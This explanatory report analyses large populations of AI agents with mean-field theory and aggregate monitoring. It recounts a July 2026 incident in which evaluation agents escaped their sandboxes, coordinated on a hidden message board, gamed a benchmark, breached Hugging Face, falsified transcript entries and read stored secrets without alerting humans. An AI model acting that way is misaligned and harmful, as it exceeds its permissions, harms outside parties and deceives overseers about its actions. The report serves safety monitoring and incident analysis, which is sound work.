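An attacker outside the population can act on all the agents at once, for example through a web page they all read, so its influence isn't limited to that of one agent among N. *Adversarial Linear-Quadratic Mean-Field Games over Multigraphs* (uz Zaman, Bhatt and Başar, 2021) models an adversary that directly affects every agent and tries to raise their average cost. With infinitely many agents, the adversary's best strategy depends only on the population average, so it doesn't need to track individual agents.

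An attacker could also make many small changes. In mean-field reinforcement learning, each agent learns by trial and error from its own observations and from an average over the others. Fujimoto and Pedersen (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI*, argue that coordinated changes, each too small to attract attention, could bias that average and harm learning. If an attacker shifts n of the N observations by ε in the same direction, the average moves by nε/N. Independent errors of the same size would mostly cancel and move it by only about √n·ε/N. With all 100,000 observations affected, the coordinated shift is about 316 times as large. Their experiments used a different learning method, so they did not test this argument.

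Planning for the worst case can itself undermine the approximation. In a robust mean-field game, players are unsure how their environment works and choose the strategy that does best under the worst possibility they consider. Wang (2026), in *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games under Model Mismatches*, constructs a game that satisfies the usual continuity conditions but whose mean-field strategies are not close to an equilibrium for any N. Some player can always gain at least

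(γκ − 1)/(1 − γ)

by deviating, where γ is the discount factor and κ can be any number above 1/γ. With γ = 0.9 and κ = 2, the gain is 8 units of payoff, whether there are ten players or ten million. The reason is that the worst case for one player can include unfavourable changes to all the others. These changes shift the whole distribution together, so they don't average out.

This is one constructed example, and Wang also gives conditions that rule out such failures. If the situation facing a deviating player approaches the one in the mean-field model as N grows, the strategies are again approximately an equilibrium. If the difference between the two situations shrinks as 1/√N and grows at most steadily over time, the possible gain from deviating also shrinks as 1/√N, as it did in Wang's numerical experiments. A large population doesn't guarantee that the two situations converge, so a modeller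 has to check that they do.

### Where the approximation works

Mean-field theory correctly predicted several of these collective effects. De Marzo and colleagues derived their tipping points from a mean-field equation. Flint and colleagues' equations matched their simulations above the critical size and explained why large Llama populations never agreed on a word for two of the pairs. These equations describe what happens once a group is large enough to matter, so they can be accurate about a population without predicting whether a single seed will die out early.

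The agents don't all have to be able to meet each other either. Passaro and colleagues compared populations in which any two agents could meet with networks in which all agents had the same number of contacts. With four contacts each, agents following the probabilities from the model QwQ-32B took up to 12 times as long to agree as they did when any two could meet. With 16 contacts they took at most 1.8 times as long, and with 256 the difference was at most 5%.

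The approximation fits best when many agents work on separate tasks for separate users and affect one another only through shared resources, such as servers with a queue. Customer-service agents that never read one another's output are a plausible example, as are coding assistants working on unrelated programs. If the agents in such a population do a few different kinds of task, the modeller can use a separate average for each kind. If the population has a scheduler, the modeller can treat the scheduler as a major player.

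The assumption that agents act independently fits badly when they exchange messages, write to a shared memory or take instructions from one another. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents whose joint projects led to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, interacted in this way. An operator can test for this before an incident by planting a harmless phrase in one agent's output and counting how many other agents repeat it. If each agent that repeats the phrase passes it to more than one other on average, one misbehaving agent could reach much of the population by the same route.

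## What can aggregate monitoring show that watching single agents cannot?

Totals and averages are a poor way to find one deviant agent, but they can reveal changes that an operator would miss in any single agent's record. The simplest example is a small change that many agents share.

In the tool-call example, each agent's hourly count has a standard deviation of 10. Suppose a new model version leads every agent to make one extra call an hour. That is a tenth of a standard deviation for a single agent, so an operator watching only that agent would need about 900 hours of its work before the excess reached three standard deviations. The average of 100,000 agents rises by almost 32 of its own standard deviations in the first hour. If a shock common to all agents also shifts their counts, with a standard deviation of one call per hour, the rise shrinks to about one standard deviation. The operator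 can solve this by giving the new version to only 1,000 agents at first. Comparing them with the rest cancels the shock, and the difference is just over three standard deviations.

### Exchangeable but not independent

Copies of one model are exchangeable if they have similar assignments, but they may be far from independent. They share their training and often their instructions, files and updates, so one bad input can lead many of them astray at the same time. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, describe what this does to an average. Let ρ be the average correlation between two agents, which is 0 if they vary independently and 1 if they always vary together. The variance of the population average is then

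(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The second term is variation that averaging can't remove, like the common shock in the tool-call example, for which ρ is only about 0.01.

This shared variation hides a lone deviant, but an operator may also want to know about the variation itself. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of skipping a required safety check in any given hour. If 100,000 agents are independent, about 1,000 of them skip it each hour, with a standard deviation of 31. If ρ is 0.01, the expected number is still 1,000, but the standard deviation is also about 1,000, so some hours have very few skipped checks and others have several thousand. Each agent's own record looks the same in both cases, averaging one skipped check per hundred hours. To tell the two cases apart, the operator has to look at how much the total varies from hour to hour.

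*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports this pattern in groups of four agents. Each agent decided, without communicating, whether to take part in an activity, and the group did best if about a third of its members took part. When each agent saw its own random identification number, the groups did about as well as if their members had chosen independently at random. When all four saw the same number, the average participation rate stayed the same, but 91% of the groups using OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and 88% of those using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash were unanimous. If the agents had chosen independently, about 20% of the groups would have been unanimous.

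These models tend to treat the number as a random draw and take part if it falls in the lowest third of the possible range, so agents with the same number usually make the same choice. Telling them to choose at random and independently of one another reduced unanimity only to 61% and 69%. An operator who averaged over many groups, or followed a single agent through many groups, would see roughly the intended rate. The operator would see the problem only by comparing the choices within each group.

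*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes a similar problem for agents that compete for limited capacity. Agents that choose independently at random overload the resource at a predictable rate, but if they reason in similar ways about the same history, they move together and total demand varies much more.

### How correlated are language models' mistakes?

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, gave ten copies of a small Llama model the same questions and found a correlation of 0.70 between their errors. N agents with this correlation provide as much information as

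N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which is 1.4 for ten copies and can never exceed 1/ρ, or 1.43. In the experiments, 40 copies were worth hardly more than five. A market in which ten copies bet on the answers was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone.

Part of this similarity comes from preference training, which teaches a model to give answers that people prefer. In one model family, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one.

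Different models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

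All of these measurements come from models answering identical questions. Agents with different tasks see different inputs, so their mistakes are probably less correlated until they read the same file or instruction. The measurements also cover wrong answers rather than misbehaviour, which could be more or less correlated across agents.

Ross and colleagues found that adding AI traders to a simulated financial market brought prices closer to an asset's true value when the traders had accurate information. But when every trader read the same misleading commentary, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its level with only random traders. In a separate test of seven models, the correlation rose with capability. The researchers recommend auditing the correlation across a population as well as evaluating each model, although all their evidence comes from simulated trading.

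### Misalignment that many copies share

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) expects shared failures to be most likely when all agents use the same base model. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation applies this concern to misalignment. He argues that an agent can be dangerous without pursuing a hidden goal everywhere, because it may behave well in most situations and misbehave only when something in its context, the text it is currently working with, leads it to. Other copies are then likely to do the same in that context, so a large group could suddenly start misbehaving.

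Anderson describes two ways this could happen. Agents could pass a harmful idea or behaviour to one another, or many agents could encounter the same harmful influence in an environment they share, such as a company's code repository or a popular website.

Misbehavior that spreads between agents would look different in aggregate telemetry from misbehavior caused by something in their environment. Spread between agents starts small and grows, so the total gives some warning if the operator checks it often enough. An influence in the environment can affect thousands of agents at once, even if they never communicate. The total then jumps in a single step, and limiting communication between agents doesn't protect them. The operator could still find the source by grouping agents according to what they have read.

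Evidence that a model has no persistent hidden goals doesn't rule out either route. Anderson considers correlated failures less dangerous than deliberate coordination by scheming agents, and notes that one recent study found that spread between agents is easy to mitigate for now. But he thinks AI developers underestimate the risk, and recommends always monitoring agents with a different model, ideally one from a different family.

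Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a reason not to expect too much from this. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two models that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept the same false claim 4% of the time if their errors were independent, and 9.8% of the time if the correlation between their errors (ρ) were 0.36. In tests of 15 open models, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example, that would reduce the 9.8% only to 8.2%, whereas halving each model's own error rate would reduce it to 4.2% even if ρ stayed at 0.36. The measured benefit was also small: pairs from different families both accepted 8.9% of false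 claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. A second way of reading the models' judgements gave a slight difference in the opposite direction. These models judged simple claims, so a monitor that reviews agents' actions could benefit more or less from a change of model family.

### Preferences that appear only in groups

Interaction can give a group a preference that tests of a single agent don't reveal. Flint and colleagues studied this in the naming game, using four models and eleven pairs of words. They compared the word an agent chose before its first meeting with the word a population of 24 copies settled on.

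Some groups amplified a preference that single agents already had. Others favoured one word even though single agents chose the two words equally often. A few settled on the word that single agents tended to avoid. For example, Llama agents tested alone preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more came to favour "gay".

The test of a single agent misses this because it covers only an agent with an empty memory. An agent that remembers up to five meetings can be in any of 1,365 memory states, and its preference may be different in each. Flint and colleagues measured the models' choice probabilities in all these states and used them in an equation for the share xₖ of agents in state k:

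dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

Here Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The first term represents agents leaving state k and the second represents agents entering it.

In populations too large for early chance events to decide the outcome, the simulations always ended where this mean-field equation predicted. In smaller populations, an operator would have to repeat the run many times to tell a group preference from chance.

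The researchers could therefore predict what a large group would do by testing a single agent in every state. This is feasible when there are only two words and five remembered meetings. But a coding agent's context may contain thousands of lines of text, so the operator can't test every possible state and has to observe the group itself.

Flint and colleagues use the term "collective bias" for a gap between the preferences of individuals and those of the group. They point out that it doesn't directly correspond to misalignment with human values. Their populations consisted of copies of one model, and any two agents could meet.

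### Separate agents and poor group outcomes

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) covers 77 practical scenarios in which several users share a limited resource. It compares a single agent serving all the users with a team of agents, one per user, that can communicate. In one setting, four to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers wanted their changes added to a shared program before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table shows the results for two Claude models.

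| Setting and measure | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Shared program: value of changes added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

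In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals or trips, and the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

Many agents in the budget setting did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. An agent that waits breaks no rule, and its log contains almost nothing for a reviewer to object to. A reviewer could detect the problem from the low value of the finished work, but only by knowing what the group could have achieved. The researchers had calculated the best possible result, which an operator usually can't do.

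Group outcomes can also hide interference between agents that individual records show. In the same setting, agents using GPT and Qwen models stopped or reduced other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually finished more valuable work than runs of the same scenario without it. An operator who watched only the group's score would see an improvement, even though agents had cancelled other users' jobs. An AI judge decided whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not check its decisions against human ones.

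Despite these poor results, separate agents don't always do worse. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the single agent. In the budget setting, adding an agent to lead the team improved results at every team size.

### Harm divided among agents

Agents can also do harm together through actions that each look acceptable. If 50,000 agents request a page from the same small organisation's website within a minute, they may make the site unavailable. Each request is ordinary, so someone who reviews one agent's log would find nothing wrong, but a count of requests to each website would reveal the cause.

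Harm divided among agents is harder to recognise when the agents do different things. Anderson gives the example of a hacking group that used Claude agents for espionage, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group split the work into tasks that looked harmless separately, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect that they were parts of an espionage campaign. Anderson argues more broadly that a group of agents may lack a safety property that every member has, or have a dangerous capability that no member has.

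Reviewing agents one at a time can miss harm that is divided among them, and so can population-wide totals, because each part may resemble ordinary work. The operator needs to connect the records of agents that serve the same user or work on the same target, and then judge the agents' combined effect. The operator can't do this if aggregate telemetry discards those connections.

### A low rate before a sudden change

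The economist Timur Kuran proposed in 1989 that revolutions surprise governments because people hide their opposition until they see enough others express theirs. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of open opponents they need to see before joining in. The same model could apply to agents that would misbehave but hold back until enough others have.

A population of 1,000 agents might include 150 that will misbehave only after seeing others do so. One has a threshold of one other agent, the next has a threshold of two, and so on up to 150. No agent misbehaves until an unrelated fault causes one of the other 850 to do so. The agent with a threshold of one follows, which makes two visible cases, so the agent with a threshold of two follows as well, and eventually all 150 have joined. If the lowest threshold had been two instead of one, no agent would have followed the faulty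 one. Before the fault, the two versions of this population have the same misbehaviour rate of zero, and the operator could not tell from totals or records of individual behaviour which one was vulnerable to the cascade.

The warning time depends on how much the thresholds differ. In this example one agent joins at a time, so the operator has 150 steps to notice. If all 150 agents had a threshold of one, they would all join immediately after the fault. If they all had a threshold of five, a single fault would have no effect, but five at once would make the whole group join. Copies of one model might well have similar thresholds. Warning time also shrinks if agents learn quickly what the others are doing, unless the operator learns it just as quickly and can stop the first few.

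Simulations that apply this model to AI agents show the same long quiet period followed by a rapid rise. They use invented thresholds and no data from real agents, so they are not evidence that agents hold back in this way.

An operator could look for such thresholds by testing agents separately. De Marzo and colleagues tested opinions in a similar way, showing an agent what the rest of its group believed and recording how its answer changed. To test for misbehaviour, the operator could show an agent simulated records of other agents breaking a rule, and increase the number of rule-breaking agents until the tested agent broke the rule too. This might fail if the agent recognised the test.

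### The same rate of more serious actions

A steady total can also hide an increase in severity. Suppose a monitor flags 100 actions a day, all minor, such as opening a file that the task didn't require. A month later it still flags 100 a day, but five involve deleting a customer's data. OpenAI faced this problem in 2026, when its overall rate stayed flat while severity rose.

The operator can avoid this by keeping a separate count for each level of severity. The count of deletions would then normally be zero, so even one deletion would stand out. But someone or something must first examine each action individually to judge how serious it is before adding it to a count.

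## What did monitoring catch and miss in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face?

OpenAI had three warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and two more before it realised that its own agents were responsible. Four of these five warnings were individual events. The other was an aggregate signal, an outage caused by the agents' combined traffic.

### The attack

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and it ran about 95% of the agents involved in the attack. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent worked in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the internet and from other agents, but all the agents could install software from the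 same package server.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, and OpenAI gave all three researchers access to its records. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. On the evening of 8 July, one of the agents set up a message board on the package server. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

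ExploitGym includes 198 tasks (22% of the total) that no OpenAI model has ever solved, and some of these are probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting their answers.

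On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that were publicly visible on the internet. Early the next morning agents extracted the first internal data from Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon they began running their own commands there. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some external process ended them, but don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

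### A few coordinators

The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent became the board's most important coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. An equal share among the 1,200 agents would have been less than 0.1% each. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators became more active.

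Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

An operator counting messages could easily have overlooked this agent. Its hundreds of assignments made up less than 2% of the board's roughly 63,000 messages, excluding files, but it mattered because of what other agents did in response.

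Wijk and colleagues used a model to identify the eleven most important leaders of the attack on Hugging Face, and all eleven had stopped by early on 12 July. The attack then slowed considerably, but this doesn't show that the attack depended on the leaders, because many ordinary participants stopped at the same time. Most agents seem to have joined without orders. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 25 gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason, while 97 showed interest in the scorer.

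### The five signals

| Date | Signal | Kind | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Staff saw an agent using an earlier message board | Individual | None reported |
| 27 June | Alert about a port sweep | Individual | Staff investigated but let the evaluation continue |
| 4 July | Outage of the package server | Aggregate | Staff rebuilt the server and restarted evaluations |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Individual, from outside | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
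| 19 July | Alert about unusual identity-related calls | Individual | Staff stopped the evaluations |

Agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving one another notes on the package server in mid-May. About two weeks later, an internal team saw an agent using the server as a message board, and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. No legitimate task involved either activity, so a single observation was enough to show that the agents were not properly isolated. OpenAI reports no action in response.

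A security tool raised the alert on 27 June after detecting a port sweep, in which a machine tries many connection points on a network to see which ones respond. Each attempt can look ordinary, so a tool has to link the attempts to one source to recognise the pattern. The responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. Agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before, but OpenAI did not discover this until July.

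Late on 4 July, the agents' combined traffic made the package server unavailable. The outage alone didn't show which agents were responsible or whether any were misbehaving, since a fault that made well-behaved agents repeat their requests could also have caused it. When the responders examined the server, they found an unauthorised user account and other evidence that agents had taken control of it. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and replaced the server with a rebuilt version that blocked the route the agents had used.

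This was the first signal that led to a substantial response, even though the two earlier ones were more specific. This may be because staff had to repair a broken server but could postpone dealing with a suspicious agent. They fixed the server's weakness but did not address the agents' tendency to look for weaknesses. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it a week earlier. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July and were using a new message board by that afternoon.

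The attack produced no alert at OpenAI that led anyone to intervene. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous system of AI agents. Hugging Face had detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Split evenly among 700 agents, that would be about 25 each. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. The records that could have identified the attackers were on OpenAI's own package server.

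The alert on 19 July was for unusual calls from the package server's accounts to systems that manage identities and access. The calls came from an intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure that played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the evaluations about five and a half hours after the alert, and in the meantime agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack. This was the first evidence connecting the two investigations, and it came a week after the attack had ended.

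Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the May and June signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response. For the first two signals, staff had seen individual agents doing something forbidden, and on 27 June they had also worked out how. They had no rule that such a finding must stop the evaluation, and this was a bigger problem than detection.

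### What other totals could have shown

The average number of tool calls would probably have been a poor way to detect the attack. OpenAI has not published the exact number of agents, but suppose there were 30,000 and the 1,200 on the board each made 50 extra calls an hour. With the standard deviation of 10 from the earlier example, about 100 such agents would noticeably shift the average. With a common shock of one call an hour, it would take about 1,800, more than were on the board. Both figures assume that the agents on the board made more calls than the others, which they may not have done.

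Misbehavior was also hard to identify from the content of the calls. ExploitGym asks agents to break into software, so well-behaved agents also probe for weaknesses and run programs that exploit them. To tell well-behaved and misbehaving agents apart, a monitor had to check what each agent was attacking.

A count of the files and directories on the package server would have been far more useful. The part of the server that held the main message board contained about 20 million of these entries by 20 July. About 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files that agents had sent one another. Wijk and colleagues examined a sample of the rest and estimate that less than 5% came from ordinary use and over 90% were related to cheating. Over the two weeks since the rebuild, this part of the server had gained an average of about 60,000 entries an hour, of which ordinary use would explain fewer than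 3,000.

An operator that knew the normal level would almost certainly have noticed a twentyfold excess. But agents had been misusing the previous server for weeks, so a baseline taken from its records might already have included the misuse. The total would also have counted the message board together with a much larger number of other attempts to cheat. It could have led staff to look at the server, but they would have had to read the entries to find the board.

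A narrower count, covering only the directories that agents created, could have given a warning within hours. Agents posted messages by putting the text in the names of directories they created. If installing software never requires an agent to create a directory in that way, the normal count is zero and the first message would have stood out. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Hugging Face's servers first disclosed internal data more than two days after that.

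The same applies to administrator accounts. After the July outage, OpenAI knew that agents could create them, and during the first hours of 20 July responders removed 22 that agents had made. The number of administrator accounts that no employee authorised should always be zero.

The other agents were not a useful source of warnings. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts, the records of what individual agents did and wrote, for attempts to alert a human. They found none, though in three to six cases an agent considered it. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but most of them continued anyway.

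### A flat rate with more serious cases

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning that agents had produced during one of the training runs behind the research model and measured how often they communicated without authorisation. The overall rate stayed roughly flat during the run, but the rate of more serious cases, such as giving other agents data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. If agents sent 1,000 unauthorised messages a day, for example, a rise in serious ones from one to ten would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in the total, but a separate count would show it clearly.

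These rates cover a single training run, and OpenAI presents them as graphs without giving the numbers in its text. OpenAI also separated minor from serious cases in a review done when it already knew which behaviour had led to an attack. In May, staff might have drawn the line elsewhere or not at all. The finding still shows that a monitor reporting only the overall rate of unauthorised communication would have recorded almost no change while the behaviour was becoming more dangerous.

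Some overall rates did rise. In a training run that contributed to the same model, OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed systems outside the limits of their tasks. Cheating also became more common during the runs behind the incident. An operator tracking either rate would have seen it rise without grading each case by severity. But most of the cheating was looking up answers on public websites or in a program's version history, so the cheating rate alone would not have revealed that some agents were learning to take over servers.

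### Would reading the agents' reasoning have given earlier warning?

OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, had it been running. In this form of per-agent monitoring, a model reads what each agent writes while working and looks for signs such as deception or attempts to get around security. At the time, OpenAI used it mainly on agents that helped its staff write code, and did not run it on these evaluations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes from OpenAI's account that the monitoring OpenAI did have was inadequate.

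Monitoring could plausibly have caught the agents before the breach. They were using a message board more than two days earlier, and their written reasoning was often explicit. Some wrote that they were excited to find other agents, and others wrote that they were cheating. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that disguised their written reasoning to fool the scorer and found no evidence of any.

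The monitor would not have needed to be very accurate, because so many agents were involved. If it had a 10% chance of flagging each of the 53 agents that posted in the first three hours, and these chances were independent, it would have had a 99.6% chance of flagging at least one. But copies of the same model reason in similar ways, so a monitor that misses one may miss most of them.

The claim is still much weaker evidence than a successful detection would have been. After the incident, OpenAI improved its retrospective reviews to find more of this kind of behaviour. If its current monitor benefited from that work, the incident is no longer a fair test of it. OpenAI also doesn't give the monitor's false-alarm rate. With 30,000 agents, a rate of 1% per agent would produce 300 false alarms, and agents assigned to hack software could easily cause more. For example, OpenAI says the safeguards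 in its public products would have flagged the agents' answers on ExploitGym as unsafe. Those safeguards could have prevented the attack by blocking the whole evaluation, but this doesn't show that they can distinguish a misbehaving agent from one doing the test properly.

An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. The responders on 27 June already knew about a message board and a route through the network, but the evaluation continued. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. With that rule, the existing tools might have been enough to stop the June evaluation, even without monitoring of the agents' reasoning.

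### How reliable is the independent review?

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI analysing about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. Their review covers 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all of their data is from 7 July or later. The review did not cover the earlier training runs, the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. It therefore supports the account of what the agents did, but OpenAI is the only first-hand source for what its staff saw in May and why they let the evaluation continue in June.

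OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the review before publication. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment, but OpenAI provided computing for their analysis, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. They knew their review could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

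The transcripts appear to be nearly complete for the main message board. The reviewers picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and another six to a likely author. Their first set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, contained only about 30% of the relevant activity.

Nobody could read this much material in six days, so the reviewers relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to search and summarise it. These agents made mistakes that the reviewers took some time to notice, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a graph. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description,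 and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The reviewers checked samples by hand and found no deliberate lies, but they can't rule them out. The counts of messages and participants are probably more reliable than the descriptions of the agents' motives, though the coordinator's 10% share is a rough estimate that combines two ways of identifying assignments.

Agents had also developed ways to make a transcript show a false result for a command, or show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such falsified entries. All the entries the reviewers found were small tests, and the agents' preparations for them were visible earlier in the same transcripts. But the search missed some cases the reviewers already knew about, so the true share is probably higher.

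OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the false entries that Wijk and colleagues found in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's monitors use different logs, but neither source settles whether they do.

These false entries are a reason for operators to compare an agent's transcript with records kept elsewhere. If the transcript shows a harmless command but the package server recorded a request to Hugging Face, the mismatch is a warning. Such records help only if the agents can't alter them. These agents had gained administrator access to the package server twice by 13 July, and the secrets they read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

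## How well does a mean-field model explain the Hugging Face attack?

The attack on Hugging Face is a demanding test of mean-field theory because the agents sent one another messages and assignments, which violates the theory's usual assumptions. In *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, Graber (2026) fitted a mean-field game to the records of 1,206 agents that used the message board. The best version reproduces most of the pattern of who joined the attack and when, but it has no coupling between the agents and can't explain the discoveries that set off the main wave.

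The records come from a timeline that Wijk and colleagues published with their review. For each agent, it gives the times when the agent first read the board, joined and left the attack, and stopped running. In all, 684 of the agents attacked, or 57%. From the afternoon of 9 July, about 22% of the agents present were attacking, and this share hardly changed for 32 hours. It then rose to about 92% in roughly 13 hours on 11 July. (The timeline apparently counts preparations as part of the attack, since the plateau began before any agent had working Hugging Face credentials.)

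### Why an agent would attack

The agents on the board could already produce correct answers, but they doubted that the scorer would accept answers obtained by cheating. They had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, which describes a judge that checks whether an agent used the intended weakness. OpenAI had left this check out of its own version, so the agents were wrong about the test they were taking. They also assumed that their transcripts had already revealed their cheating, and that even an honest solution would therefore come too late.

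In Graber's model, each agent on the board decides whether and when to attack, in the hope of altering that evidence. Once it starts, it can't stop. Its decision depends on these quantities:

- π is the probability, in the agent's view, that the scorer checks how it got its answer.
- ψ is its chance per hour, while attacking, of becoming able to alter the record of its own work.
- η is the chance per hour, as the agent perceives it, that someone catches it and it scores zero.
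- M is the number of agents on the board, as a share of all 1,206.
- a measures how quickly attackers find a general method that would work for everyone, and ε how much an agent cares about the others' benefit from it.

A passing score is worth 1. An agent that doesn't attack expects 1 − π, unless the others find a general method. If it manages to alter the record, its expected score rises to 1, a gain of π. If someone catches it, it loses the 1 − π it would otherwise have expected. Attacking is therefore worthwhile at a given moment when

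π(ψ + εaM) > (1 − π)η.

The left side is the agent's belief in an audit multiplied by its ability to alter the record, including some credit for helping the others. The right side is the perceived risk multiplied by what the agent has to lose. Solving for π gives the threshold

π** = η / (η + ψ + εaM),

with M at its peak. The peak was 0.474, when 572 agents were on the board. Graber proves that if the agents' shared belief is no higher than π**, none of them attacks, whatever the others do.

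Each attacker also makes it more likely that someone finds the general method, which gives the remaining agents a reason to wait. In the range of beliefs that matters, each attack therefore makes further attacks less attractive, unlike in a bank run, where each withdrawal encourages more. Agents reacting separately to the same news can produce a wave of joining like the one on 11 July, even though it looks like a bank run.

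### How discoveries lower the threshold

If a is zero, there is no general method to find, and the threshold simplifies to η/(η + ψ). In the best-fitting version of this case, η is 0.001, so agents see a 1 in 1,000 chance of being caught each hour. Their ability to alter the record, ψ, starts at 0.0001 per hour and doubles with each of six discoveries that agents posted on the board. The last column uses Graber's assumed distribution of beliefs, a log-normal with a median of 0.37. Labels in quotation marks come from the record.

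| Latest discovery | Time (UTC) | ψ | Belief needed to attack | Agents with a stronger belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.0001 | 0.91 | 19% |
| Working credentials | 10 July, 09:42 | 0.0002 | 0.83 | 21% |
| Leaked token | 10 July, 11:54 | 0.0004 | 0.71 | 26% |
| Reading files on Hugging Face's servers | 11 July, 04:42 | 0.0008 | 0.56 | 35% |
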